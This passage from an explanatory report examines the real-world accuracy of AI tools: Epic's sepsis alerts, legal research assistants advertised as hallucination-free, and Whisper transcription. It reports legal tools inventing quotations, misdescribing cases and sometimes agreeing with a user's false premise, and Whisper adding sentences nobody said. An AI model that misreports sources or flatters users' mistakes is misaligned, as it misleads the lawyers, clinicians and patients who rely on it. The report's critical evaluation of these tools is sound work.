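| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign that clinicians suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The results in the first row look good, but they include scores from patients who already had sepsis. In the last row, the model does no better than chance. Its positive predictive value of 5% is about what a hospital would get by flagging patients at random, because 4.9% of stays involved sepsis.

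Prediction is harder early in a stay, when the record contains less, so leakage does not explain the whole drop. To account for this, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but none of the doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of the decline therefore probably reflects the difficulty of early prediction, and the rest is consistent with Epic's model having relied on clinicians' decisions.

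The strictest and most relevant standard is whether the alert comes before clinicians act on their own. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. An alert that comes after that order gives them little new information.

### What staff could see

A patient whose sepsis the software misses is no worse off than without the software, as long as staff stay just as watchful. But staff may come to feel reassured when there is no alert. Kamran and colleagues warn that if clinicians relied on the model, the 80% of sepsis cases it failed to flag in time might not get prompt monitoring and treatment.

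False alerts can also lead to unnecessary antibiotics, draw staff away from patients who need them more, and cause alert fatigue, in which people who have dismissed many wrong alerts start to dismiss correct ones. These harms are plausible, but the studies of the model's accuracy did not count them, and none of those studies traced a death to the model.

The pattern was almost impossible to see from the bedside. Michigan's figures work out to about 22 newly flagged patients a day across the health system. Fewer than three of them had sepsis, and about five other patients with sepsis went unflagged each day. Any one doctor would have seen only a few of these patients. When an alert was correct, the doctor had often already ordered a blood culture, so the software seemed to confirm a sound judgement. Missed cases produced no alert, like the wanted cars that Roseville's cameras failed to read.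 Doctors also could not easily judge the model's accuracy from memory, because a patient's sepsis may become clear only after another shift has taken over.

Measuring the model's performance took tens of thousands of records showing the time of every score and every order. Hospitals have that data, but they often install such tools without testing them locally. Epic shared performance figures with its customers, but the Michigan researchers complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non-peer-reviewed model performance documents", in a passage quoted by McKnight's Senior Living.

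### Other hospitals and a pandemic

One health system's result may not apply elsewhere. Lyons and colleagues (2023) compared the model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Very sick patients often have abnormal vital signs and blood results whether or not they have sepsis, which makes it harder to tell who has it. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients, which would mean that the hospitals with the most sepsis benefit least.

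Differences between departments of one hospital can be just as large. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 95% of the clinical variables it examined were associated with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% in intensive care.

Epic's first version did not always work well in emergency departments, however. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments during 2023. The alert caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within its six-hour window, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The hospitals had introduced the model in December 2022, a year and a half after the Michigan study appeared.

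Performance can also change within a hospital over time. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts as COVID-19 reached four health systems. Between the third week before each system's first case and the third week after it, the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. This was partly because the remaining patients were sicker on average, since the systems cancelled routine surgery and healthier patients stayed away. But the loss of healthier patients would not by itself have increased the total number of alerts, which rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%.

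The study measured drift in the number of alerts, not in their accuracy. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. Staff could see the surge in alerts for themselves, unlike the two-thirds of sepsis cases that the model missed. Nurses at Michigan noticed the increase, and the health system paused the alerts in April 2020.

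### Epic's reply and the evidence for the model

Epic disputed the Michigan study. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, the company said the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had failed to acknowledge two published studies of the model's performance. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic also objected to the researchers' low threshold, saying a higher one would have produced fewer false positives.

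Epic's argument about the threshold is weak. Michigan's threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, a higher one would have missed more than 67% of cases, and the AUC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold. Epic's point about calibration is better, but adjusting only the scale of the scores would not have changed the AUC either. Michigan would have had to change the model's weights. Epic's strongest argument was about the definition of sepsis, since Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was correct on its own terms. But a hospital that read 0.76 to 0.83 on the information sheet would reasonably have assumed that the figures measured how well the model gave early warning.

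Epic can also point to evidence that patients benefited. In 2022 Tarabichi and colleagues published *Improving timeliness of antibiotic administration*, a randomised trial in an emergency department. Patients received antibiotics sooner when the model's alerts went to both doctors and pharmacists. The trial tested the alert together with a procedure for acting on it, which is how hospitals ought to use such alerts. Another group, whose work Kamran and colleagues cite, found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

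Cull and colleagues (2023) compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced alerts from the model, and found that the odds of dying in hospital with sepsis were 44% lower afterwards. Dutta and colleagues consider this result prone to bias. The study identified sepsis from billing codes. A hospital that looks harder for sepsis will also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if treatment does not improve.

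Alerts in general may well help. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of various systems and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used an alert system. Epic also has a separate score, the Deterioration Index, for patients who are getting worse for any reason. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports an 18% reduction in mortality when a New Jersey health system connected that score to automatic calls for an emergency team.

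### The second version

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out. Epic released the new model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, instead of billing codes. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own patients' data.

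This time the model performed about as well as its vendor claimed. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained the model. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

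| Health system | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Median warning before clinicians acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

The warning times cover only the patients whom the model correctly flagged, but they are still a marked improvement on the first version. The AUC for scores from before clinicians acted was between 0.80 and 0.90, which is also a marked improvement.

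No hospital could safely copy another's settings, though. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch well under 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the best AUC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon or Emory, because sepsis was rarer among its patients.

Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers' 60% figure also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as misses lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%, although no alert could have given much warning of sepsis that was present almost on arrival.

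A subtler problem is that researchers who identify Sepsis-3 from records count only patients who had a culture and antibiotics. This excludes patients whose sepsis nobody treated, so the study could not show whether the model finds them. Clinicians could also see the alerts, which may have prompted some of the orders that made a patient count as a case. Dutta and colleagues avoided this second problem at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts by running the model for almost six months without showing clinicians the scores. They found an AUC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3, in line with Epic's figures, and no sign of drift.

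When they kept only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics or blood cultures, the AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall. It fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. Their conclusion that performance did not significantly degrade before clinicians recognised sepsis is therefore slightly too favourable, but 0.75 is still well above the first version's 0.47.

The warning may also be less useful than it looks. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read about eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At Mass General Brigham, the model's median warning came 3.4 hours before that point. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case description than on a busy ward,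 so the true gap between them and the model is probably smaller.

False alerts remain the main weakness. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the version that had not been trained on local data, using 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Judged in the usual way, by each patient's highest score, it had an AUC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for every true one. Clinicians, however, receive a series of scores and must decide each time whether to act. When the researchers assessed the predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

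Other teams that scored individual predictions got higher AUCs, from 0.75 to 0.86, over similar periods. They used locally trained models, which may explain some of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, so the model could not score higher just by predicting more risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common.

The evidence on muting excess alerts is mixed. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend muting them, for example for eight hours after a patient's first alert, and found that this greatly reduced the number of alerts. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, an eight-hour mute cut the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because early false alerts suppressed later correct ones. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should test the model with the mute switched on.

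Neither of the large 2026 evaluations measured whether the second version saves lives. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. The second version did better at all four health systems that ran both side by side, where the original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. A hospital still using the original would have to check its own records to find out where in that range its alert falls.

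## Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Legal research software can now answer a lawyer's question in a few paragraphs, with links to the cases behind each point. Because the lawyer can open those cases straight away, a mistake ought to be easier to catch than a false sepsis alert, though checking whether a judgment supports the sentence that cites it can mean reading all of it.

Hallucination became a notorious problem for lawyers in 2023, when one in New York faced sanctions for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Later that year, the two companies that have long dominated American legal research released AI tools. LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters added AI-Assisted Research to Westlaw. Both companies told lawyers that their tools dealt with hallucination.

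### What the vendors promised

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content and building in checks. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023 for $650 million, said its assistant CoCounsel did not make up facts, because it either answered from reliable legal sources or did not answer. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), who quote these statements in *Hallucination-Free?*, found that none of the companies had provided clear evidence for them.

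The promises rested largely on a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An ordinary chatbot answers from what its language model absorbed in training, like a student in a closed-book exam. It may well know when the US Supreme Court decided a famous case, but for an obscure one it may produce a plausible year that is wrong. RAG turns this into an open-book exam:

1. The software converts the question into a form it can search with, often a list of numbers that represents the question's meaning.
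2. It searches a database of cases, statutes and other documents for the texts that match most closely.
3. It gives those texts to a language model together with the question.
4. The model writes an answer, and the tool shows the documents it drew on.

The search can fail because passages with similar wording may concern unrelated law. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Some searches also require legal reasoning first, to identify the issue. When asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, a second Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI, found documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the issue was negligence.

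A document can also be on the right subject but not apply, because it comes from another state or a later court has overruled it. Search software that compares texts may not detect this.

The model can misread a document even when the search finds the right one. Westlaw's tool stated that a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in the virtual world Second Life, but in the passage it cited, the court was only describing an announcement by the company being sued.

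The tools list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could work out the likely causes of each hallucination. Many hallucinations had more than one likely cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
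| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw's tool often retrieved relevant documents but gave wrong conclusions about them, while Lexis+ AI more often retrieved the wrong document. A lawyer using Westlaw's 2024 tool should ideally have checked its answer against the cited passage. A Lexis+ AI user also needed to check that the case was the right one to cite.

### How a real citation can support a wrong answer

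Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 decision from the Eastern District of Virginia, but Judge Brinkema wrote it, and it was an obscure, unpublished order. The search probably matched the plaintiff's name, William Luther, and the word "judge", which appears nine times in the order of about 900 words.

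The citation was still "hallucination-free" as LexisNexis meant the term. Jeffrey Pfeifer, the company's chief product officer, explained in LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) that "linked" means the user can open the reference by hyperlink. If a citation has no link, the company could not validate it against its own data. The promise therefore covers whether the cited document exists, but not whether it supports the answer. As Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also keep it.

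Thomson Reuters executives used the word "hallucination" inconsistently. A 2023 press release applied it to any answer that sounds plausible but is completely false. In a podcast a few months later, Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". His next sentence was about made-up case names and statutes, so he may have meant only those. A lawyer who came across only the "nearly zero" claim would have expected almost no false answers of any kind.

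### The 2024 tests

Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, put 202 questions to the three tools. They registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams. Seventy were about recent changes in the law or differences between courts, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

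The researchers judged whether each answer was correct and whether it was grounded. An answer was correct if it was relevant and contained no factual error, even if it was incomplete. A correct answer was also grounded if it cited legal documents that supported its main points. "Same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry" is correct, but it would be misgrounded if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

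An answer counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or cited a source that did not support its claims, and as accurate only if it was correct and cited sources that supported it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
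| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI overall, but only because it gave so few complete answers. The last column, calculated from the others, shows that almost half of its complete answers were wrong or misgrounded. A vendor can lower a tool's hallucination rate by making it refuse more questions, so the rate means little without the share of questions the tool answers.

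For comparison, the researchers tested GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, without access to a legal database. It hallucinated more often than any of the legal tools, which suggests that retrieval helped. But GPT-4 answered more questions than either Thomson Reuters tool, and the answers those tools did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

Westlaw's tool was at a disadvantage because a single false statement made the whole answer count as a hallucination, and it wrote the longest answers. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Length probably does not explain the whole difference in hallucination rates. If Lexis+ AI had written 350-word answers with the same chance of error per word, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained a hallucination, still below Westlaw's 44%.

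People graded the answers by hand, and lawyers can disagree about whether a case supports a point. To check the grading, a fourth person regraded 48 answers without seeing the first grades and agreed on 85% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some individual grades are therefore debatable, but this much disagreement could not lower Westlaw's hallucination rate from a third of answers to almost zero.

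A more important limit is that the researchers chose difficult questions, because lawyers need research most when the law is unsettled. They say that their figures do not estimate how often the tools hallucinate in everyday use, but the results do refute the claim that RAG had solved the problem.

### The vendors' objections

Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, so the first version of the study, in May 2024, covered only Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a library of guides and articles instead of cases and statutes. Critics objected to the comparison, and the law firm technologist Greg Lambert had good evidence. Ask Practical Law AI had accepted the false premise that Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case. When Lambert put the same question to AI-Assisted Research, it corrected the error.

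Thomson Reuters also said that the researchers had used the wrong product, and then gave them access to the right one, Westlaw's AI tool. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that the Westlaw tool was accurate more often than Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated almost twice as often.

LexisNexis objected that the researchers had defined hallucination broadly and had tested its software just before an upgrade in late April 2024. The objection about timing is fair, and the study includes the caveat that its results do not cover the new version. The objection about the definition is weaker, because a lawyer who relies on an answer that the cited source does not support is in trouble even if the link to the source works.

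LexisNexis also used the study in its advertising. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), dated 1 June, announces accurate responses at "more than three times" the rate of a Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. The claim was true, but it compared a general research tool with a much more limited one. Two days before that announcement, Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) had added results for Westlaw's tool, the closer competitor. Lexis+ AI was accurate only about one and a half times as often as Westlaw's tool.

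Thomson Reuters replied in a post by Dahn, which Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) reported on 10 June. Dahn wrote that AI-Assisted Research was about 90% accurate in internal tests "based on how our customers use it". Thomson Reuters said that the tests used hundreds of real research questions, and that two lawyers graded each answer, with a more senior one settling disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford study had included types of question that customers rarely or never ask.

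This could explain some of the gap between 90% and 42%, but probably not all of it. The 52 questions least like ordinary legal research asked for simple facts or contained a false premise. Even if the tool had got all of those wrong, its accuracy on the other 150 would have been only 57%. Counting every incomplete answer as accurate would raise the overall figure to 67%. Both adjustments together could reach 90% only if all 52 of those questions had produced hallucinations, but the tools were most accurate on questions with false premises, and hallucinations were also common on general research questions.

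The rest of the gap must come from easier questions within each category, more lenient grading, or both. Magesh and colleagues published a random half of their questions, answers and grades, and held back the other half so that developers could not train on it. Thomson Reuters did not publish its internal test data, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

Even by the company's own figure, the tool is far from avoiding hallucinations. If one answer in ten is inaccurate and errors are independent, a lawyer who asks ten questions while preparing a brief has a 65% chance of receiving at least one inaccurate answer. Thomson Reuters did warn users on the tool's home page that it could "occasionally produce inaccuracies" and that they should do additional research.

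### Later tests and newer products

The 2024 results are now old and do not cover two later releases. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a lawyer's commentary on the study, notes that LexisNexis released a new assistant, Protégé, in January 2025 and that Thomson Reuters released a new version of CoCounsel that August.

In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, published a comparison that, unlike the Stanford study, included a group of lawyers who researched the same questions without AI. Three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and the lawyers each answered 210 questions, according to LawSites. Law firms and academics graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

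| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Counsel Stack | 81% |
| Alexi | 80% |
| ChatGPT | 80% |
| Midpage | 79% |
| Lawyers | 71% |

The lawyers took an average of 23 minutes per question, compared with seconds or minutes for the AI systems. An error rate of 20% falls short of a promise of no hallucinations, but the lawyers' rate was higher, at 29%. The lawyers did better on about a third of question types, particularly those that required careful interpretation, such as reconciling conflicting cases.

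Vals graded the quality of the sources separately. The legal products averaged 76% and ChatGPT 70%, so access to a legal database seems to have improved the citations more than the answers. Neither score is a hallucination rate, so they are not directly comparable with the Stanford figures.

The biggest vendors are missing from these results. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex withdrew before publication, saying the test did not suit enterprise tools. Thomson Reuters had entered CoCounsel in an earlier Vals report, in February 2025, but that report covered tasks such as summarising documents and analysing transcripts, not traditional legal research questions.

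More recent tests by Vals AI cover the general models that such products can run on. The best model on its *LegalBench* leaderboard scored 88.6% in October 2026, but most LegalBench tasks give the model the text it needs, so they test the reading and writing half of a RAG system and not the search. The best score that month on Vals AI's *Immigration Bench*, which has 262 questions written by experts in US immigration law, was 75.4%. These results suggest that better models have not made legal errors rare, although a product with a good database might do better or worse than the model inside it.

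Vendors' language has changed too. Ju, in *Redline comparison for AI legal research at small US law firms*, describes "Fiduciary-Grade AI" as Thomson Reuters' standard for high-stakes professions. This term does not specify an error rate that researchers could test, whereas they could test whether linked citations were free of hallucinations once they had settled on a definition.

### The Farris brief

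John Farris pleaded guilty to drug-trafficking charges in Kentucky and appealed against a finding that he had played a leading role, which counted towards a longer sentence. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload documents from the case to CoCounsel, which drafted the brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours before filing it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572* dates the filing to October 2025.

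The judges became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources or anywhere else the court looked. The sources were real. The brief also stated that an earlier decision, *Washington*, had reversed a sentence increase like Farris's, when it had upheld one. It cited another, *Anthony*, as a case with no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although that defendant had conceded that he had.

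In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit held that citing real cases did not excuse Farris's lawyer, Howe, and pointed to the Stanford study as evidence that even tools from trusted legal companies need checking. Howe accepted full responsibility. The court removed him, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline, which would be the first in his 40-year career. Farris, who had no part in this, had to wait for a new lawyer to start the appeal again.

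The three invented quotations are hard to reconcile with Casetext's 2023 promise that an earlier version of CoCounsel did not make up facts. They also show that a database of real cases gives little protection when the model misreports their contents. However, one brief does not show how often CoCounsel makes such mistakes, and Howe used it to draft an argument, which is a different task from answering a research question.

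### What checking costs

Thomson Reuters (2024) said that AI-Assisted Research saved "hours of work". The saving depends on how much verification the answer needs. The lawyers in the Vals test took 23 minutes per question. If a tool answers in one minute and cites four cases that each take two minutes to confirm, the task takes nine minutes and the lawyer saves 14. If each case takes five minutes to read properly, the task takes 21 minutes and the lawyer saves only two.

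Vendors can reasonably reply that some checks are quick, though these catch only some kinds of error. Dahn wrote that lawyers can typically spot inaccurate answers quickly by using the references and KeyCite, Westlaw's service for checking whether a case is still good law.

| Check | Error it can reveal | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Open the link | The case does not exist | The case exists but is irrelevant |
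| Look up the case's status | A later court overruled it | The case is valid but describes a rule that is not |
| Search for the quotation | The words are not in the case | The answer paraphrases the case wrongly |
| Read the case | The case decided something else | The tool missed a more important case |

In an answer about abortion law, Lexis+ AI cited a real case that no court had overturned, and LexisNexis's own citation service marked the case with a positive symbol. But the answer came from a passage describing *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Checking that the cited case existed and had not been overturned would therefore have missed the error. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

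In many answers, Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspected that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that KeyCite had flagged. If so, a feature meant to protect lawyers from bad citations also removed the citations that could have alerted them to the errors.

Lawyers can also make an error harder to find. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks around fabricated quotations in a brief but left the false legal claims in place. A text search would have exposed the quotations, but after the edit, only someone who read the cases could have found the mistake.

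Law firms have struggled to measure whether the tools save time overall. The large firm Paul Weiss tested one legal AI product for nearly a year and a half without producing definite figures because, as Stanford HAI reports, checking the output made any gains "difficult to measure". The gains are probably clearest early in a project, when a lawyer wants a list of cases and would have read them anyway. They are smallest for a finished brief like Howe's, where the lawyer has to verify every quotation and case description before signing it.

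## Speech transcription and medical notes

A doctor who doubts an AI-written note of a consultation has to check it against a recording, if one still exists, or against memory, whereas a lawyer can check an AI answer by opening the cases it cites.

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model, in September 2022 and described it as having near "human level robustness and accuracy", according to Fortune (2024). Anyone can download Whisper and build it into a product. ABC News' *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* reports that developers have used it in products ranging from call centres to voice assistants. Nabla, a medical note-taking tool built on Whisper, had transcribed more than 7 million doctor visits, according to 2024 press reports cited in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and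 colleagues, 2026).

OpenAI's description is fair for clear speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports an error rate of only 3.5% for Whisper's large-v3 model on a standard test of English speech. But Whisper also adds whole sentences that nobody said.

### How silence turns into sentences

Whisper's two main parts are an encoder, which converts the sound into numbers, and a decoder, which writes the transcript piece by piece, choosing each piece to fit both the sound and the text so far. The decoder is a language model, like the ones behind chatbots. When speech is clear, the sound largely determines what the decoder writes. When the sound is faint or absent, the decoder relies on which words usually follow one another and writes something fluent. It should stop writing when there is silence, but Zolkepli says stopping is what it does worst.

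The text Whisper invents often resembles the end of an online video, such as "Thank you for watching!" In a test on Swiss German, *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found a subtitle credit at the end of one transcribed conversation. Whisper probably learned these phrases from subtitled videos, where they tend to appear when nobody is speaking.

Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3 on 42 clips of an empty room. The model produced words for 26 of them (62%) and at least a full stop for all 42. It also produced words for 97% of 600 music clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test in which 40% of recordings without speech resulted in text. These are stress tests, and the rates for recordings of people talking are far lower. But medical consultations also include silences, such as when the doctor types or examines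 the patient.

Invented text barely changes the word error rate, the usual measure of transcription quality. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In a 1,000-word consultation, an invented ten-word sentence about a drug adds one percentage point, the same as mishearing "a" as "the" ten times.

### The *Careless Whisper* study

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used nearly 40 hours of interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection. The 437 speakers described pictures, retold fairy tales and talked about their lives. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others were a control group.

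The researchers cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran them through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text usually changed between runs, so the team looked for segments where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said. They checked these by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true number was probably higher, because this method misses any invented text that was the same in both runs.

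Across the two runs, 312 transcripts contained invented text, and the researchers classed 38% of these as harmful. The harmful ones included violent or sexual content, made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and text that imitated a broadcaster or pointed to a website. When one speaker described a viral illness, Whisper added that the person had taken "hyperactivated antibiotics". The researchers judged harm by what the text could do if someone relied on it. The transcripts were made for research, and nobody was treated on the basis of them.

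The 1.4% figure is now out of date. When the team reran the 187 segments in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 still produced invented text. In a random sample of 250 segments, one had newly invented text.

Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and found no comparable invented text. This comparison favours Whisper's competitors, because the researchers had chosen segments on which Whisper failed. But Mei and colleagues tested Whisper and services from the same five companies on AphasiaBank interviews in October 2023, and they too found invented text only in Whisper's transcripts.

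### Whose words the software gets wrong

*Careless Whisper* found invented text in the transcripts of 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia, compared with 1.2% for the control group. This is likely because people with aphasia pause more. No voice was detectable in 41% of their recording time, compared with 15% for the control group.

This gap is modest and depends on the unit. The table also includes the October 2023 test, which used longer segments. The last two rows are calculated from the average segment length.

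| Segments with inventions | Aphasia, spring 2023 | Control, spring 2023 | Aphasia, October 2023 | Control, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all segments | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Per 1,000 words spoken | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Per hour of audio | 4.0 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

In the first study, speakers with aphasia had more inventions per word but fewer per hour. In the second, they did much worse on every measure and accounted for 53 of the 56 inventions that Mei and colleagues confirmed. The researchers checked only some of the files by hand, so these rates are minimums. The overall rate was 0.9%, which describes neither group well. A hospital that tested the software on its own staff's voices might see almost no inventions and conclude that its patients were safe too.

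Ordinary transcription errors were also more common for people with aphasia, and not only in Whisper. Averaged across the six services, the word error rate was 7% for the control group, 13% for people with fluent aphasia and 21% for those with non-fluent aphasia, who struggle to produce words. Whisper ranked third of the six for one of the mildest types of aphasia and last for the most severe. A service with the lowest average error rate can therefore still be the least accurate for the patients who most need it.

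Those tests are three years old, and Google, for one, has since replaced the model. But Whisper's large-v3 model is still widely used, with about 4.6 million downloads a month in 2026. Zolkepli tested it on 58 languages, using 20 clips in each. In the typical language it got 7.5% of characters wrong, but the average across languages was 30.5% because it did very badly in some. The error rate was 15% or more in 23 languages.

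Adapting a model to one group can make it worse for others. A version of Whisper that developers had tuned for Malay made more errors in the typical language than there were characters to transcribe, which is possible because added text counts as an error. A buyer who tested only English would have missed this, because the model's error rate on the English test was 3.5%, the same as large-v3's.

There is less evidence on accents. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) shows that error rates can depend heavily on settings. Whisper's error rate for one speaker fell from 23.8% to 3.3% after the researchers added a short text prompt encouraging it to keep words such as "um". *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* lists the ability of medical note-taking tools to understand different accents among the topics that need more research.

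### Why the fix is harder than keeping quiet

Developers can reduce invented text by detecting silence and skipping it, or by deleting phrases that Whisper is known to make up. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) found no text added after the end of the audio when Whisper ran with OpenAI's newer settings. But these protections are separate from the model, and some popular software for running Whisper omits several of them. A hospital therefore cannot tell from the name "Whisper" which protections it is getting.

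Retraining the model to invent less text can also make it miss real speech. Another Malay version, trained partly on recordings without speech, wrote words for only 17% of silent clips. But it recovered just 41% of phrases that people had spoken, compared with 70% for OpenAI's model. In a medical setting, this would mean leaving out symptoms that patients had mentioned.

Zolkepli got better results by also training on recordings of people actually saying the commonly invented phrases. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 83% of spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 48% of a set of real recordings without voices, but these were chosen because an earlier model had failed on them.

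### From conversation to medical note

Medical note-taking tools, often called AI scribes, transcribe conversations and also draft medical notes from them. At Stanford Health Care, for example, a doctor records the conversation on a phone app, and within minutes the software drafts sections on the patient's history, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. The doctor then reviews the draft and confirms having done so, according to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*.

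The language model that writes the summary can make mistakes even when the transcript is perfect. It may leave out something important, add something nobody said, or attribute a statement to the wrong person.

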